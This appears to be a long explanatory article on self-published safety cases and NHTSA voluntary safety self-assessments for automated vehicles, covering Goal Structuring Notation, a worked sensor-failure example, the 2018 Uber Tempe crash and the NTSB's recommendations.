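# Self-published safety cases and safety self-assessments for autonomous vehicles, compared with frontier AI risk reports

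## Safety cases, automated driving and self-certification

Companies that build self-driving vehicles publish their own accounts of why those vehicles are safe. Some are short summaries that follow guidance from the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road safety regulator. Waymo, which operates driverless taxis, and Aurora, which operates driverless trucks, have published much longer accounts that explain in some detail their reasoning for removing the human driver. Frontier AI developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models, now publish comparable documents called risk reports, which argue how much catastrophic risk their models pose given the safeguards around them. In each case, the company that wants to deploy the product also writes the argument that it is safe enough.

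### Automated driving systems

An automated driving system (ADS) is the hardware and software that together perform the whole driving task on a sustained basis. Most of what carmakers sell as driver assistance falls outside that definition. A proposed NHTSA rule in the Federal Register (2025), the US government's official journal, distinguishes the two by whether a human is expected to pay attention. An ADS does the driving without that expectation, whereas driver support features help a person who remains in charge.

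Engineers usually classify a vehicle's automation on a scale from SAE International, a standards body for the vehicle industry. At level 0 the human does all the driving, perhaps with warnings or emergency braking. At level 1 the car handles either steering or speed, and at level 2 it handles both, but the human must still watch the road. At level 3 the human may look away but must take over when an alert sounds. At level 4 nobody needs to be ready to take over as long as the vehicle stays within set conditions, and level 5 has no such conditions. "ADS" means levels 3 to 5. The SELF DRIVE Act of 2026, a bill before Congress, uses the same cut-off. Sidley's *Members of Congress Propose a New Bill to Regulate Autonomous Vehicles*, a law firm's commentary, notes that the bill would incorporate the SAE levels into federal law for the first time.

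The operational design domain, or ODD, is the set of roads, speeds, weather and other conditions in which engineers intend the system to drive. The same software might be safe on a dry suburban grid at 35 mph and unsafe on an icy mountain pass, so a safety claim means very little without an ODD. A company can make its claim easier to support by narrowing the ODD, which is often the responsible thing to do.

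### Claim, argument and evidence

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a given use in a given setting. NHTSA's *Framework for Automated Driving System Safety* (2020), a request for public comment on how the agency might oversee automated vehicles, uses nearly the same definition and adds that the case must be verifiable.

A safety case has three parts. The claim is a statement that could turn out false, such as "the truck stops safely after a sensor fails". The evidence is material a reader can inspect, such as test logs, calculations and crash records. The argument is the reasoning that connects the evidence to the claim. If a company reports ten million test miles without explaining how they bear on the claim, a reader cannot tell whether a sensor ever failed during those miles.

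Safety arguments get long, and their gaps are hard to spot in prose. Many engineers therefore draw them in Goal Structuring Notation (GSN), which researchers at the University of York developed in the early 1990s. REF's *The Goal Structuring Notation*, a case study from the UK's national assessment of university research, lists Rolls-Royce, British Aerospace and Lloyd's Register among the first industrial partners. The current rules are in the SCSC Assurance Case Working Group's *Goal Structuring Notation Community Standard* (2021). A rectangle holds a claim, which GSN calls a goal. A parallelogram holds a strategy, the reasoning that breaks a goal into smaller goals. A circle, called a solution, points to a piece of evidence. Context boxes fix the scope of a claim, and an oval marked "A" holds an assumption, which the author states without support. Solid-headed arrows run from each goal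 down to whatever supports it. These arrows may never form a loop, because a claim could then support itself.

GSN also uses a hollow diamond under a goal to mark a line of argument that the author has left undeveloped. An argument written in GSN is not necessarily true. The standard is explicit that the notation only documents what an author asserts, so that others can see where to challenge it.

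### A worked example

In an example with invented figures, a driverless truck's operational design domain (ODD) is divided highways at up to 65 mph, in dry weather or rain. The top claim is that the truck brings itself to a safe stop if any one sensor fails on the road. One context box gives the ODD, and another defines "safe stop" as stationary on the shoulder, clear of the traffic lanes, with hazard lights on. An assumption oval records that two sensors never fail at once. The strategy splits the top claim into four subclaims that follow the event in order from failure to standstill.

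| Subclaim | Evidence |
|---|---|
| The truck detects the failure within half a second. | Logs of track tests in which engineers unplug or corrupt each sensor in turn |
| The remaining sensors see at least as far as the truck needs to stop. | A stopping-distance calculation, and range measurements with each sensor switched off |
| The truck steers onto the shoulder without striking other traffic. | Simulations with varied traffic, and track runs that check the simulator |
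| Brakes, steering and hazard lights work whichever sensor has failed. | An analysis of the wiring, and bench tests |

The second subclaim can be checked by calculating the truck's stopping distance. At 65 mph the truck travels at v = 29 metres per second. If it takes t = 0.5 seconds to detect the fault and then brakes gently at a = 2 metres per second squared, it stops in d = vt + v²/2a, or about 226 metres. If the range measurements, all taken on dry days, show 250 metres with any one sensor off, the subclaim looks sound.

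Then an engineer finds a log from a drive in the rain. With one sensor switched off, the truck first detected a stationary car at 150 metres. The ODD includes rain, so the log is counter-evidence that defeats the subclaim about range. In GSN, the engineer would add a circle for the log, draw a dashed arrow from it to the subclaim, and cross out the subclaim.

The dry-day measurements are still accurate, but they do not support a conclusion about rain. The SCSC Assurance Case Working Group warns reviewers that it is easy to attack valid evidence when the weak point is how the author used it. The argument needed all four subclaims to hold, so the top claim is now unsupported, although no one has shown that the truck will crash.

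The company could now fit a better sensor, remove rain from the ODD, or slow the truck down in the wet. At 52 mph the same formula gives about 147 metres, just within the 150 metres that the sensors achieved. The company could also omit the log, and anyone who read only the published version could not tell. For this reason, the GSN standard treats critical review as essential good practice while a case is being written, approved and maintained, and recommends that reviewers look for counter-evidence.

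### From oil platforms to UL 4600

Safety cases became widely known through the Piper Alpha disaster of July 1988, when explosions and fire destroyed the North Sea oil platform and killed 167 people. Lord Cullen, the judge who led the public inquiry, recommended in his 1990 report that every offshore operator submit a safety case to a regulator, and British regulations made this compulsory in 1992. Rail operators came under a similar duty in 1994. Nuclear operators were already preparing comparable files for their site licences before Piper Alpha, and the military came to require safety cases for aircraft and other equipment. The UK Ministry of Defence's *Goal Structuring Notation and Claim Trees* gives guidance on setting out the argument that a system is "tolerably safe". In these industries, safety cases are written mainly for a regulator or certifying authority, not the general public.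 That body reviews the case, often with an independent assessor's help, and can reject it. An offshore operator may not run its platform without an accepted case.

Carmakers instead had process standards for their own engineers, and the two most relevant ones both relied on a human driver. ISO 26262 covers electrical and electronic failures. As NHTSA describes it, engineers rate each hazard by how severe the harm could be, how often the vehicle meets the situation, and how well the driver could control the vehicle when the system fails. The last factor has no obvious meaning when there is no driver. ISO 21448 covers systems that perform badly even though nothing has broken, for instance because glare obscures a camera's view. In 2020 it was chiefly a standard for driver assistance at levels 1 and 2.

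UL, a US safety standards organisation, published UL 4600 in April 2020. NHTSA describes it as the standard UL developed primarily for automated driving systems. A developer that follows it writes a safety case made up of goals, argumentation and evidence, and much of the standard is a long list of topics the case must address. It sets no pass mark, such as a maximum crash rate or a minimum number of test miles, so two companies could both follow it and accept quite different levels of risk. It also calls for independent assessment by people who did not write the case. Following the standard is voluntary, but in 2020 NHTSA asked for comments on whether and how to build it into federal oversight.

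### Self-certification in the United States

A vehicle manufacturer in the United States does not need a federal official to approve its design first, whereas an offshore operator in Britain needs a regulator's acceptance before it starts. Under the U.S. Code's *Certification of compliance* (2020), the manufacturer itself certifies, on a label fixed to each vehicle, that the vehicle meets the applicable federal safety standards. It may not do so if, exercising reasonable care, it has reason to know that the certificate is materially false or misleading. A neighbouring section bans the sale of any new vehicle that fails the applicable standards or lacks this certification.

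Zoox, for example, builds a robotaxi to its own design and certified that its vehicles met federal safety standards. NHTSA opened an investigation into that certification after Zoox had already built the vehicles. In August 2025 NHTSA closed the investigation and granted Zoox an exemption for demonstration use, on condition that the company remove or cover every statement that the vehicles complied with the standards.

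No federal standard covers how well an ADS drives, so a vehicle could satisfy every one and still run red lights. When NHTSA gave Zoox a second exemption in July 2026, for commercial service, it had to release the company from requirements in eight standards, all about equipment. Hunton's *NHTSA Takes Major Steps in Establishing an Autonomous Vehicle Framework* (2026), another law firm's summary, lists them as windshield defrosting, wipers, lamps, rear visibility, brakes, protection against interior impact, glazing and occupant crash protection.

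NHTSA has explained why it had not set a performance standard for automated driving systems (ADS). A federal standard must be objective and practicable, with a repeatable test and a clear line between pass and fail. NHTSA divides what an ADS does into sensing, perception, planning and control, and in 2020 it did not yet know what to measure for each of these or what result should count as a pass. It argued that a premature standard might use the wrong metric and give the public a false sense of security, or hold back better designs. It also doubted that an obstacle-course test alone could adequately judge competence. These points are reasonable, but the lack of a standard left the field to rely on voluntary documents, perhaps for longer than NHTSA intended. Six years later, NHTSA's *Trump’s Transportation Department Cuts Red Tape to Safely Fast-Track Automated Vehicle Innovation* announced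 a three-year, $5 million consortium to speed up work on the "first-ever AV performance standards".

Until such standards exist, the agency's main tools apply after vehicles are on the road. Under the Vehicle Safety Act, when the agency finds a defect that poses an unreasonable risk to safety, the manufacturer must recall the vehicles and fix them. NHTSA has repeatedly used this power over software. Sidley's *NHTSA Proposes Sweeping Voluntary Program for Vehicles With Automated Driving Systems* points out that NHTSA may open a defect investigation even if a vehicle meets every standard or holds an exemption from some. The agency has somewhat more say in advance when a company needs an exemption, since it can attach conditions such as crash reporting. Some states, including California, require their own permits. But a company that puts an ADS into an otherwise ordinary vehicle, with a steering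 wheel and pedals, can meet the federal standards without showing any federal official a safety case.

### Four kinds of document

Companies publish several kinds of documents about the safety of automated driving. Their names overlap, and people loosely call most of them "safety cases". Comparing what each kind would contain about the truck and its failed sensor helps distinguish them.

In a summary self-assessment, a company would write a sentence or two stating that the truck has backup sensors and pulls over if one fails. In 2017, NHTSA invited companies to publish such documents, called voluntary safety self-assessments (VSSAs), and listed 12 safety elements for them to address. By June 2020, it counted 23 developers and automakers that had published one. The agency valued the format partly because a company could describe its approach without revealing intellectual property, but this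 also limits what a reader can check.

A published method explains how the company decides whether to release a vehicle. It might describe how engineers choose which faults to inject, who reviews the results and who signs off. An outsider can judge from this whether the procedure is sensible, but not whether a particular truck passed, because a truck can get poor results even when the method is excellent.

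In a safety case framework, the company publishes the top claim about the sensor failure, the four subclaims under it and perhaps the strategy that connects them. It leaves out the evidence, which Goal Structuring Notation (GSN) draws as circles. Readers can look for missing branches and might ask why no subclaim mentions two sensors that share a power supply. They could not have found the problem with rain, because that was in the unpublished logs.

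Only the completed safety case also includes the evidence. It would contain the fault-injection results, the 226-metre calculation, the range measurements with the weather on the day and, if the company were honest, the log from the wet afternoon. NHTSA described disclosing some or all of a safety case, to the agency or to the public, as more extensive transparency than a VSSA, because it would include the results of the company's own tests against its own thresholds and the reasons those results justify its confidence. Companies have commercial reasons to withhold that material.

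## How NHTSA's voluntary safety self-assessment works

NHTSA introduced the voluntary safety self-assessment (VSSA) in 2017 to replace a stricter document it had proposed in 2016. The VSSA covers fewer topics and has no signatures, and companies address it to the public instead of to the agency.

### The 2016 safety assessment letter

NHTSA's *Federal Automated Vehicles Policy* of September 2016 proposed a "safety assessment letter" that companies would send to the agency's chief counsel for each automated system, at least four months before they began testing a new feature on public roads. The letter would cover 15 areas: data recording and sharing, privacy, system safety, cybersecurity, the human-machine interface, crashworthiness, consumer education, registration and certification, post-crash behaviour, compliance with laws, ethical considerations, the operational design domain (ODD),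 object and event detection, fallback to a safe state, and validation methods.

For each area, the company would mark one of three lines to show that it met the guidance, that it did not, or that the area did not apply. A named company official would then sign and date that line. NHTSA also wanted a new letter after any significant update, including a software update that changed the speeds, roads or weather in which the vehicle could drive itself.

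The letter was to be voluntary at first, but NHTSA wrote that the process "may be refined and made mandatory through a future rulemaking". In written testimony that March, NHTSA (2017) presented the 15-point letter as central to its guidance on vehicle performance.

California's draft rules for automated vehicles already referred to the letter. R Street Institute's *California’s proposed autonomous vehicle rules could be improved*, a think tank commentary, objected that a state should not force developers to comply with nonbinding federal guidance, and asked California to remove the references.

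In September 2017 NHTSA replaced the whole policy with *Automated Driving Systems 2.0* (ADS 2.0), which introduced the VSSA in place of the letter. NHTSA dropped the four-month lead time and the signatures. Companies would "presumably wish to update" their documents, but the agency no longer expected a new one after each significant change. It also ruled out any mechanism to compel companies to publish and any federal approval of what they published.

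The three lines became two, and a company now indicates either that it considered a safety element during development or that the element does not apply. A company that considered crashworthiness but handled it poorly could truthfully choose the first option, whereas in 2016 it would have had to decide whether to sign a statement that it met the guidance.

NHTSA also dropped privacy, ethical considerations, and registration and certification from the list, and narrowed "data recording and sharing" to recording. The Competitive Enterprise Institute, which favours light regulation, welcomed the cuts in *NHTSA Releases Improved Federal Automated Driving System Guidance*. It argued that privacy belongs to the Federal Trade Commission, that registration belongs to the states, and that nobody agrees on an ethical framework for these vehicles. The privacy argument is reasonable, since NHTSA has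 little expertise there. The registration argument is harder to reconcile with the 2016 policy, which pointed manufacturers to identification rules that the federal Department of Transportation already had.

### The 12 safety elements

Twelve elements remained. The Paperwork Reduction Act requires federal agencies to estimate how much work their requests for information will cause the public, so NHTSA had to estimate how long a company would spend on each element. NHTSA's *Information Collection Request Supporting Statements*, filed in early 2025, lists these estimates in hours.

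| Safety element | What NHTSA suggests a company address | Estimated hours |
|---|---|---|
| System safety | A design process that looks for hazards and plans for malfunctions | 30 |
| Operational design domain | The roads, places, speeds and conditions in which the system drives | 25 |
| Object and event detection and response | How the system notices and reacts to road users, obstacles, emergency vehicles and work zones | 45 |
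| Fallback (minimal risk condition) | How the vehicle reaches a safe state after a failure or outside its ODD | 90 |
| Validation methods | Tests of normal driving, crash avoidance and fallback | 90 |
| Human-machine interface | How the vehicle tells occupants or remote staff what it is doing | 25 |
| Vehicle cybersecurity | Protection against attacks, and plans for responding to them | 25 |
| Crashworthiness | Protection of the occupants and of other road users | 25 |
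| Post-crash behaviour | Steps such as shutting off fuel or moving out of traffic | 25 |
| Data recording | Records from which investigators can reconstruct a crash | 90 |
| Consumer education and training | What staff, dealers and owners learn about the system's limits | 45 |
| Federal, state and local laws | How the system follows traffic law, and when it may have to depart from it | 85 |

These add up to 600 hours. They cover writing the summary, because NHTSA assumed that companies would already have done the engineering.

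NHTSA's guidance on validation methods is typical of the discretion it gives companies. NHTSA suggests that tests may combine simulation, a closed track and public roads, and that either the company or an independent third party may run them. It doesn't specify how many miles or scenarios to test or what result would count as a failure, because no agreed standard existed. Each company chooses its own method and decides when the results are good enough.

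### What a summary entry looks like

NHTSA wrote an example for one element, crashworthiness, to show companies what to write, using an imaginary level 4 vehicle with four seats and two large doors. Every main entry in NHTSA's *Voluntary Safety Self-Assessment Template* contains the word "summary". The two entries under "structural integrity" are a summary of crash simulations, component tests and physical tests, and a summary of the benchmarks used in testing. Other entries cover unusual seating layouts, child seats and injuries to pedestrians.

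This invented sentence would fit the first entry well: "We simulated frontal, side and rear impacts and confirmed the results in physical crash tests." But a reader would not learn from it how fast the impacts were, what forces the test dummies experienced, or whether the vehicle passed. The entry on benchmarks is closer to checkable, although a company could name a benchmark there without giving its own score.

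NHTSA intended the documents to be this brief. It asked for concise information, told companies to leave out confidential business information, and said the assessment should not recount every action a company had taken.

Some companies went further than the template. During the COVID-19 pandemic, BMW published a VSSA for a level 3 system that would drive on limited-access highways while the person behind the wheel did something else. *New Automated Vehicle Safety Self-Assessment from BMW Reveals AV Technology Progress*, an analysis by the Eno Center for Transportation, a think tank, rated it among the most thorough published by then. BMW covered all 12 elements in its own order and gave the most space to the human-machine interface. That makes sense for level 3, because the most delicate moment is when the car prompts the human to take over.

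Even so, BMW gave the time for this handover only as "several seconds". At 65 mph, a car travels 87 metres in three seconds and 290 metres in ten. BMW also wrote that it was running numerous studies with people who had no experience of automated driving. The Eno Center observed that other companies had not specified a handover procedure either.

### Who reads the assessments

A company writes its own VSSA, chooses the format and posts it online, usually on its own website. Under NHTSA's *Paperwork Reduction Act Statement for the Voluntary Safety Self-Assessment*, the company can then choose whether to ask the agency to add the document to a public index. NHTSA set up the index after participants at a public workshop in October 2017 asked for a single place to find the documents.

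NHTSA estimates that a company spends about $70,600 worth of labour on one assessment. The agency's own part takes very little time. A staff member may need less than an hour to read an assessment and about two minutes to post the link, and NHTSA puts the total cost to the government at $256.24 a year. The agency neither reviews nor approves the assessments, and its *Voluntary Safety Self-Assessment* page, which hosts the index, carries a notice that a listing is not a federal endorsement. Staff do use the documents as a starting point for research meetings, where they learn more about a company's testing and its safety case, but the public does not necessarily see what the company discloses there.

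NHTSA says the VSSA should show the public, particularly states and consumers, that companies are considering safety, working with the Department of Transportation, encouraging the industry to set its own safety norms, and building public trust through transparency. It adds that companies get an opportunity to "showcase their approach to safety". Public acceptance was already a goal of the 2016 policy, but NHTSA also said then that the letter would help the agency and the public evaluate how companies were addressing safety.

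A company could meet all four purposes with a document that gives no evidence about whether its vehicle is safe. NHTSA is not quite consistent about whether a VSSA should provide that evidence. In the 2025 filing it describes the VSSA as a "high-level summary" of how companies are considering the elements, and elsewhere as a way for them to "demonstrate the safety" of their systems. The template and the two-minute listing fit the "summary" description much better. Critics who call the documents marketing brochures are mostly objecting to the claim that they demonstrate safety.

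According to NHTSA, states that require a permit for testing or deployment review the company's VSSA before they issue one. They also use it to brief police and first responders and to educate the public. This is in some tension with ADS 2.0, in which NHTSA strongly encouraged states not to write its guidance into law because it feared conflicting rules. State officials can take a VSSA into account, but NHTSA does not want states to make its contents mandatory.

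At least one permit application included much more than the VSSA. When Waymo applied to run vehicles without a test driver, it used its published safety report, the VSSA, as an overview and gave officials additional documents.

### How many companies take part

In the 2025 filing, NHTSA cut the number of assessments it expects each year from 20 to 4. Staff listed companies that were on the index, held California permits, or had reported crashes to NHTSA, then removed those that had stopped operating in the United States. This left 59 companies, 27 of which had published a VSSA. NHTSA did not expect all of the other 32 to publish one, so it based its estimate on the average of the previous three years, which was four.

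The earlier forecast of 20 assessments a year was far too high from the start, so the lower forecast does not show that companies lost interest. After the 2017 guidance came out, NHTSA expected the pool of developers to grow from 45 to 60. But *Perspective on Voluntary Safety Self-Assessments* (Williams, 2019), a slide presentation by an NHTSA research official, listed only 16 assessments that were public in June 2019. The figures behind the new forecast are also flawed, because NHTSA's table of publication dates includes at most eight assessments from 2019 or earlier, half of those 16. Some of the missing companies have probably closed, and others may appear under the date of a newer edition.

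However, NHTSA wrote in the same filing that it knew of no company that had updated its full VSSA, though two had added appendices. Waymo had in fact updated its report. Waymo (2017) described a first safety report with more than 3.5 million test miles on real roads. Waymo (2020) reissued the report with more than 20 million, and again went through NHTSA's 12 elements. VentureBeat reported that the company had released a new edition every year since October 2017. NHTSA had few such documents to follow, so the fact that it missed these editions suggests that nobody there was comparing versions.

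On 2 August 2026 NHTSA had 26 companies on the index. Ten of them were already on Williams's list in 2019, and 16 were not:

- On the 2019 list: Apple, Aurora, Ford, GM, Mercedes-Benz (for its level 3 system), Navya, Nuro, Nvidia, Waymo, Zoox
- Not on the 2019 list: Autonomous a2z, Bot Auto, EasyMile, Einride, Ike, Kodiak, Mars Auto, May Mobility, Motional, Plus, Pony.ai, Stack AV, Torc Robotics, Volkswagen, Waabi, WeRide

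A second list on the page gave only the names of nine more companies, whose links NHTSA had removed because they no longer worked: Argo AI, AutoX, Local Motors, Locomation, Lyft, Robomart, TuSimple, Starsky Robotics and Uber.

The list of removals is also incomplete. BMW's VSSA is on neither list, although the Eno Center reported that it had been on NHTSA's website. Williams named six other assessments in 2019. Five are on the list of removals, but the sixth, a joint Mercedes-Benz and Bosch document about level 4 and 5 vehicles, is on neither list.

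NHTSA is cleared to keep running the programme until 30 April 2028, but its *Updating and Expanding Guidance on Safe Development and Deployment* announced in 2026 that the agency would replace ADS 2.0 chapter by chapter.

### Which sentences could turn out false

Williams noted that some companies took a basic approach while others discussed each element at length. A better test of a VSSA than its length is how many of its claims could turn out to be false and who could check them.

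Apple's *Our Approach to Automated Driving System Safety* (2019) is one of the shorter assessments, with seven pages, one of which covers verification. Waymo's 2020 report runs to nearly 50. The Los Angeles Times (2017) quoted a passage from Waymo's 2017 edition about using simulation to turn one difficult left turn into thousands of variations, some with joggers zigzagging across the street. The last two rows of the table below come from excerpts that Williams showed without naming the companies. They concern fallback instead of validation, but show how much the wording matters.

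| Source | Statement, in paraphrase | What would show it to be false |
|---|---|---|
| Apple | Every proposed software change first goes through simulation against predetermined criteria. | One change that skipped simulation. Only Apple's records would reveal it. |
| Apple | An independent verification team writes a rigorous test plan. | The lack of such a team. Nothing could disprove "rigorous". |
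| Apple | Software reaches public roads only after it passes simulation and closed-course tests. | One release that had failed a test. Again, only Apple would know. |
| Waymo, 2017 | Engineers can explore thousands of variations of one left turn. | A simulator that could not do this. |
| Waymo, 2020 | The vehicles have driven more than 20 million miles on public roads. | Mileage logs with a lower total. |
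| Waymo, 2020 | Every vehicle has a second computer that can bring it to a safe stop if the main one fails. | One vehicle without the computer, or one failed test. |
| Waymo, 2020 | The company comprehensively evaluates safety before it allows driverless operation. | Nothing, without a definition of "comprehensively". |
| Unnamed company | After a critical fault of its safety controller, the vehicle turns on its hazard lights, sounds the horn, holds the steering where it was and slows at a constant rate. | One such stop without the horn. A bystander could notice. |
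| Unnamed company | After a malfunction, the vehicle slows down, or pulls over and stops, "as appropriate". | Nothing, because any response could count as appropriate. |

Apple's statements about its procedures could be false, but outsiders cannot check them. They also depend on "predetermined criteria" that Apple never states, so the description would fit software that had to avoid every simulated collision as well as software that could collide in one scenario out of a hundred. Apple's page on verification contains no numbers. The easiest statement to check is that Apple required a safety driver and an operator in the front seats whenever the car was in automated mode, because anyone on the pavement could see whether they were there. Those two people were central to Apple's argument. Its hazard analysis assumed that a safety driver would always be present, and Apple did not claim that the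 car could manage without one.

Apple wrote that it used data on disengagements, the occasions when automated driving stops and the human takes over, to demonstrate what its system could do. Its seven-page document gives no disengagement rate. *Apple Releases Whitepaper Detailing Its Approach to Automated Driving System Safety* (2019), from the technology news site iClarified, cites California's public reports for 2018, in which Apple averaged 1.1 miles per disengagement and Waymo 11,154.3. These figures are a poor way to rank companies, since a company that tells its drivers to intervene early, or that tests on harder streets, will look worse. They still give readers more information about the state of Apple's system in 2018 than Apple's document does.

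Waymo's statements are more specific, though they vary in what they establish. The sentence about the left turn describes what the simulator can do, and would be true even if the car failed half of the variations. The 20 million miles could be checked against logs, but the total doesn't show what happened during those miles. The claim about the second computer is the most useful of the four for a reader interested in safety, because it identifies a particular failure and how the vehicle should respond. A graphic near the front of the report mistakenly gives the number of Americans over 40 with impaired vision as 12 billion.

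The two unnamed companies described much the same event, a vehicle that has to stop because something has gone wrong. The one that listed the horn, the lights and the steering gave readers enough detail to question its approach. Without seeing any test data, an engineer could ask how a vehicle that holds its steering where it was would handle a fault that occurs just as the road begins to bend, and the company would need an answer.

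## The marketing-brochure criticism and the attempts to require more

The complaint that self-assessments read like marketing began when Waymo's was the only one. In *Companies’ Failure to Publish Robot Car Safety Self-Assessments*, a press release from about January 2018, John Simpson of the Californian advocacy group Consumer Watchdog described Waymo's report as "more like a marketing brochure" than a detailed safety analysis. He gave Waymo some credit for publishing anything. Forty-nine companies then held permits to test self-driving cars in California, and he was most bothered that the others had not followed Waymo, even for the publicity.

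By September 2018 GM and Ford had published assessments too, and Simpson extended the criticism to all three companies. He told the Detroit News that the assessments resembled "slick marketing brochures" and did not show which tests the vehicles had passed. *Few Carmakers Submit Self-Driving Car Safety Reports* (Laing, 2018) gave their lengths as 33 pages for GM, 44 for Ford and 43 for Waymo, so the problem was not that they were too short. GM wrote of a "rigorous focus on safety" and Ford of "rigorous training and certification" for the people in its test cars, and both claims seem hard to disprove. Both companies also wrote that two people rode in each test vehicle, which a bystander could check.

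Simpson put much of the blame on NHTSA because it had set no real standards for what an assessment should contain. That seems fair, since the agency's template called for summaries and the three companies had supplied them. Among the companies that had not published assessments, Honda told the newspaper it had no plans to do so in the near future, Hyundai was not releasing anything yet, and Volkswagen intended to wait until it was testing in the United States.

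A few months after an Uber test car killed a pedestrian, NHTSA's deputy administrator, Heidi King, defended the voluntary approach in a speech that summer. She argued that it suited a technology still in development and that "a need to regulate hasn't been demonstrated".

### Uber's crash in Tempe

On 18 March 2018, one of Uber's self-driving test cars struck and killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. It was the first fatal crash involving a test vehicle under the control of an automated driving system (ADS). The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), an independent federal agency, investigated the crash. It can recommend changes to companies and regulators but cannot require them.

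The car detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the impact, when she was about 350 feet away. Its software did not classify her correctly or predict that she would cross its path. Uber had also designed the software to suppress braking briefly after detecting an emergency, and had switched off Volvo's own collision warning and automatic braking while the car drove itself. The last safeguard was the employee behind the wheel, whose account was streaming a television show for the whole trip. The NTSB concluded that an attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid the crash or make it less severe. It also found that Herzberg was crossing illegally, away from a crosswalk, and that drugs may have impaired her perception and judgment.

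Uber published a VSSA on 2 November 2018, seven and a half months after the crash and about seven weeks before it resumed testing on public roads. Uber had no VSSA at the time of the crash, so the crash cannot show that one misled anyone. But the NTSB's findings allow a guess at how useful one would have been. The left column below contains invented statements that Uber could have published in early 2018 without lying.

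| What Uber could have written | What the NTSB found |
|---|---|
| We prohibit phone use, and cameras record our operators. | Managers checked the video infrequently, usually after a possible infraction. Investigators found no evidence that anyone had checked this operator's video before the crash. |
| Our policy requires drug tests before hiring, at random and after a crash. | The operator took no test at any of these points. |
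| Operators complete at least three weeks of training. | The training was real. It included a closed course with motorised dummies that stood in for pedestrians. |
| A trained operator monitors every automated drive. | Uber had used two people per car until about five months before the crash, then gave one person both jobs. |
| A senior manager is responsible for safety. | This was the head of operations, who had no experience in safety management. |

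A reader could not have learned from any of these statements that the safeguards were weak, but someone with the power to ask for records could have found out. Uber could not document how often managers checked the video, and the few checks they made between April 2017 and February 2018 caught 18 operators breaking the phone policy. Nine lost their jobs and nine received more training. An inspector who saw those figures would presumably have asked what more frequent checks would find.

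After the crash, Uber put a second person back in each car, installed cameras that alert an operator who looks away for several seconds, set up a separate safety department, and stopped suppressing emergency braking. It also re-created the crash in simulation with software from September 2018 and reported that the car would have recognised Herzberg from about 88 metres and braked in time. This result is encouraging, but it came from Uber's own simulator. Laing (2020) reported in *Uber Expands Self-Driving Safety Report After NTSB Slams Culture* that Uber updated its VSSA in August 2020 and promised to publish more safety information.

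### The NTSB's two recommendations

The NTSB treated Uber as one example of a wider problem. By the time it reported in November 2019, 16 companies had filed a self-assessment, and it compared them with the 62 that held a permit to test in California with an operator on board. The comparison is rough, because the 16 were a national total that may have included companies not testing in California, and the permit count dated from January. In 2020, FreightWaves' *Uber AV crash spotlights federal inaction on safety* reported that 23 of 66 Californian permit holders had filed. But 23 was also NHTSA's count of all companies that had published a self-assessment by June of that year, so the number among permit holders may have been lower. On either set of figures, most companies testing in California had not published a self-assessment.

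The filings also varied in quality. Ensar Becic, who managed the investigation, told a conference in 2020 that "some are quite detailed and technical" while others "are marketing brochures". *Regulators, Mount Up*, published by The Truth About Cars in November 2019, included a similar remark from him. His assessment was more generous than Simpson's, and the differences between the published documents support it.

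The NTSB traced the variation to the design of the programme. Filing was voluntary, the guidance was cursory, and NHTSA did not assess what it received. On monitoring the person behind the wheel, which mattered most in Tempe, NHTSA had only encouraged companies to consider whether such monitoring was "reasonable and appropriate". In NTSB (2019), a set of letters sent that December, the board's chairman made two recommendations to NHTSA:

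- **H-19-47:** require anyone who tests, or intends to test, a developmental ADS on public roads to submit a safety self-assessment to the agency.
- **H-19-48:** set up a process for the ongoing evaluation of those assessments, and determine whether each plan includes appropriate safeguards for testing, including adequate monitoring of the operator's attention where relevant.

Neither recommendation asks NHTSA to approve a plan before testing begins, so NHTSA could have carried out both without becoming a licensing body. The NTSB did discuss approval in its report, and Becic later called it "a minimal safeguard". According to Transportation for America's *“Voluntary safety assessments” for automated vehicles will result in more deaths* (2019), Jennifer Homendy, then a member of the NTSB's board, called NHTSA's existing plan "actually laughable".

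H-19-47 would not have achieved much without H-19-48, as an earlier NTSB investigation illustrates. In Las Vegas, an automated shuttle without a steering wheel was involved in a minor crash on its first day of service. To import the vehicle, its operator, Keolis, had filed a declaration with NHTSA stating that a trained attendant would always be on board and in a position to take control. The attendant was on board and paying attention, but he did not have easy access to the manual controller (NTSB, 2021). The declaration was mandatory, but it still gave NHTSA an inaccurate picture.

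### NHTSA's reply of March 2020

NHTSA (2020) replied on 6 March, within the 90 days the NTSB had requested. James Owens, the acting administrator, wrote that the agency knew of no consensus among developers about how to evaluate the information in safety self-assessments for safety. He added that voluntary disclosure was "the best and quickest way" to advance transparency and safety, and that requiring reports would not be appropriate at that time. NHTSA would reconsider the recommendations when there was "greater understanding and consensus". Owens asked the NTSB to classify the reply as acceptable.

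The first argument is strong. To grade an assessment, NHTSA staff would have needed some idea of what a good answer looked like, and there was no agreement on that for much of what an ADS does. The NTSB conceded that it would be difficult to develop a standard measure even of how well a system perceives its surroundings. A bad measure can also do harm. California requires companies to report how often their automated driving disengages, and critics cited by the NTSB had pointed out that a company could lower its count by letting the software keep driving in riskier situations. If NHTSA had graded companies on a similar measure in 2020, it might have rewarded the wrong ones.

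But H-19-48 was mostly about the safeguards around a test, which are easier to judge than how well the software drives. An official can ask who watches the safety driver, and how often, without understanding machine perception. Pennsylvania was already reviewing such safeguards. It offered a permit to companies that submitted either NHTSA's self-assessment or a risk plan designed by the state, and two companies used the federal document. State officials asked all six applicants for more documentation or clarification before granting any permits. They also wanted either a second person in the front seat or enhanced operator training for tests above 25 mph.

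Pennsylvania's review was small and legally voluntary, and the NTSB acknowledged that no comprehensive study had examined whether state rules of this kind improve safety. Even so, the state's transport department questioned six testing plans without waiting for the industry to agree on metrics, and NHTSA could have started with a similar review. The lack of consensus also doesn't explain why NHTSA declined H-19-47, since companies can file a document before anyone agrees on how to evaluate it.

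The claim that voluntary disclosure was quickest was plausible in 2020. Companies had published one assessment by the start of 2018, three by that September, 16 by 2019 and 23 by mid-2020, while a federal rule might have taken years to produce any. The claim weakened over time. In early 2025 NHTSA still counted 32 companies out of 59 that had published nothing, and a requirement begun in 2020 would probably have reached most of them by then. NHTSA also showed in 2021 that it could move faster than ordinary rulemaking when it ordered companies to report crashes. The same legal power might not cover a safety plan, and in 2018 the Trump administration had argued that it could not force companies to publish one. Owens did not repeat that argument in his letter.

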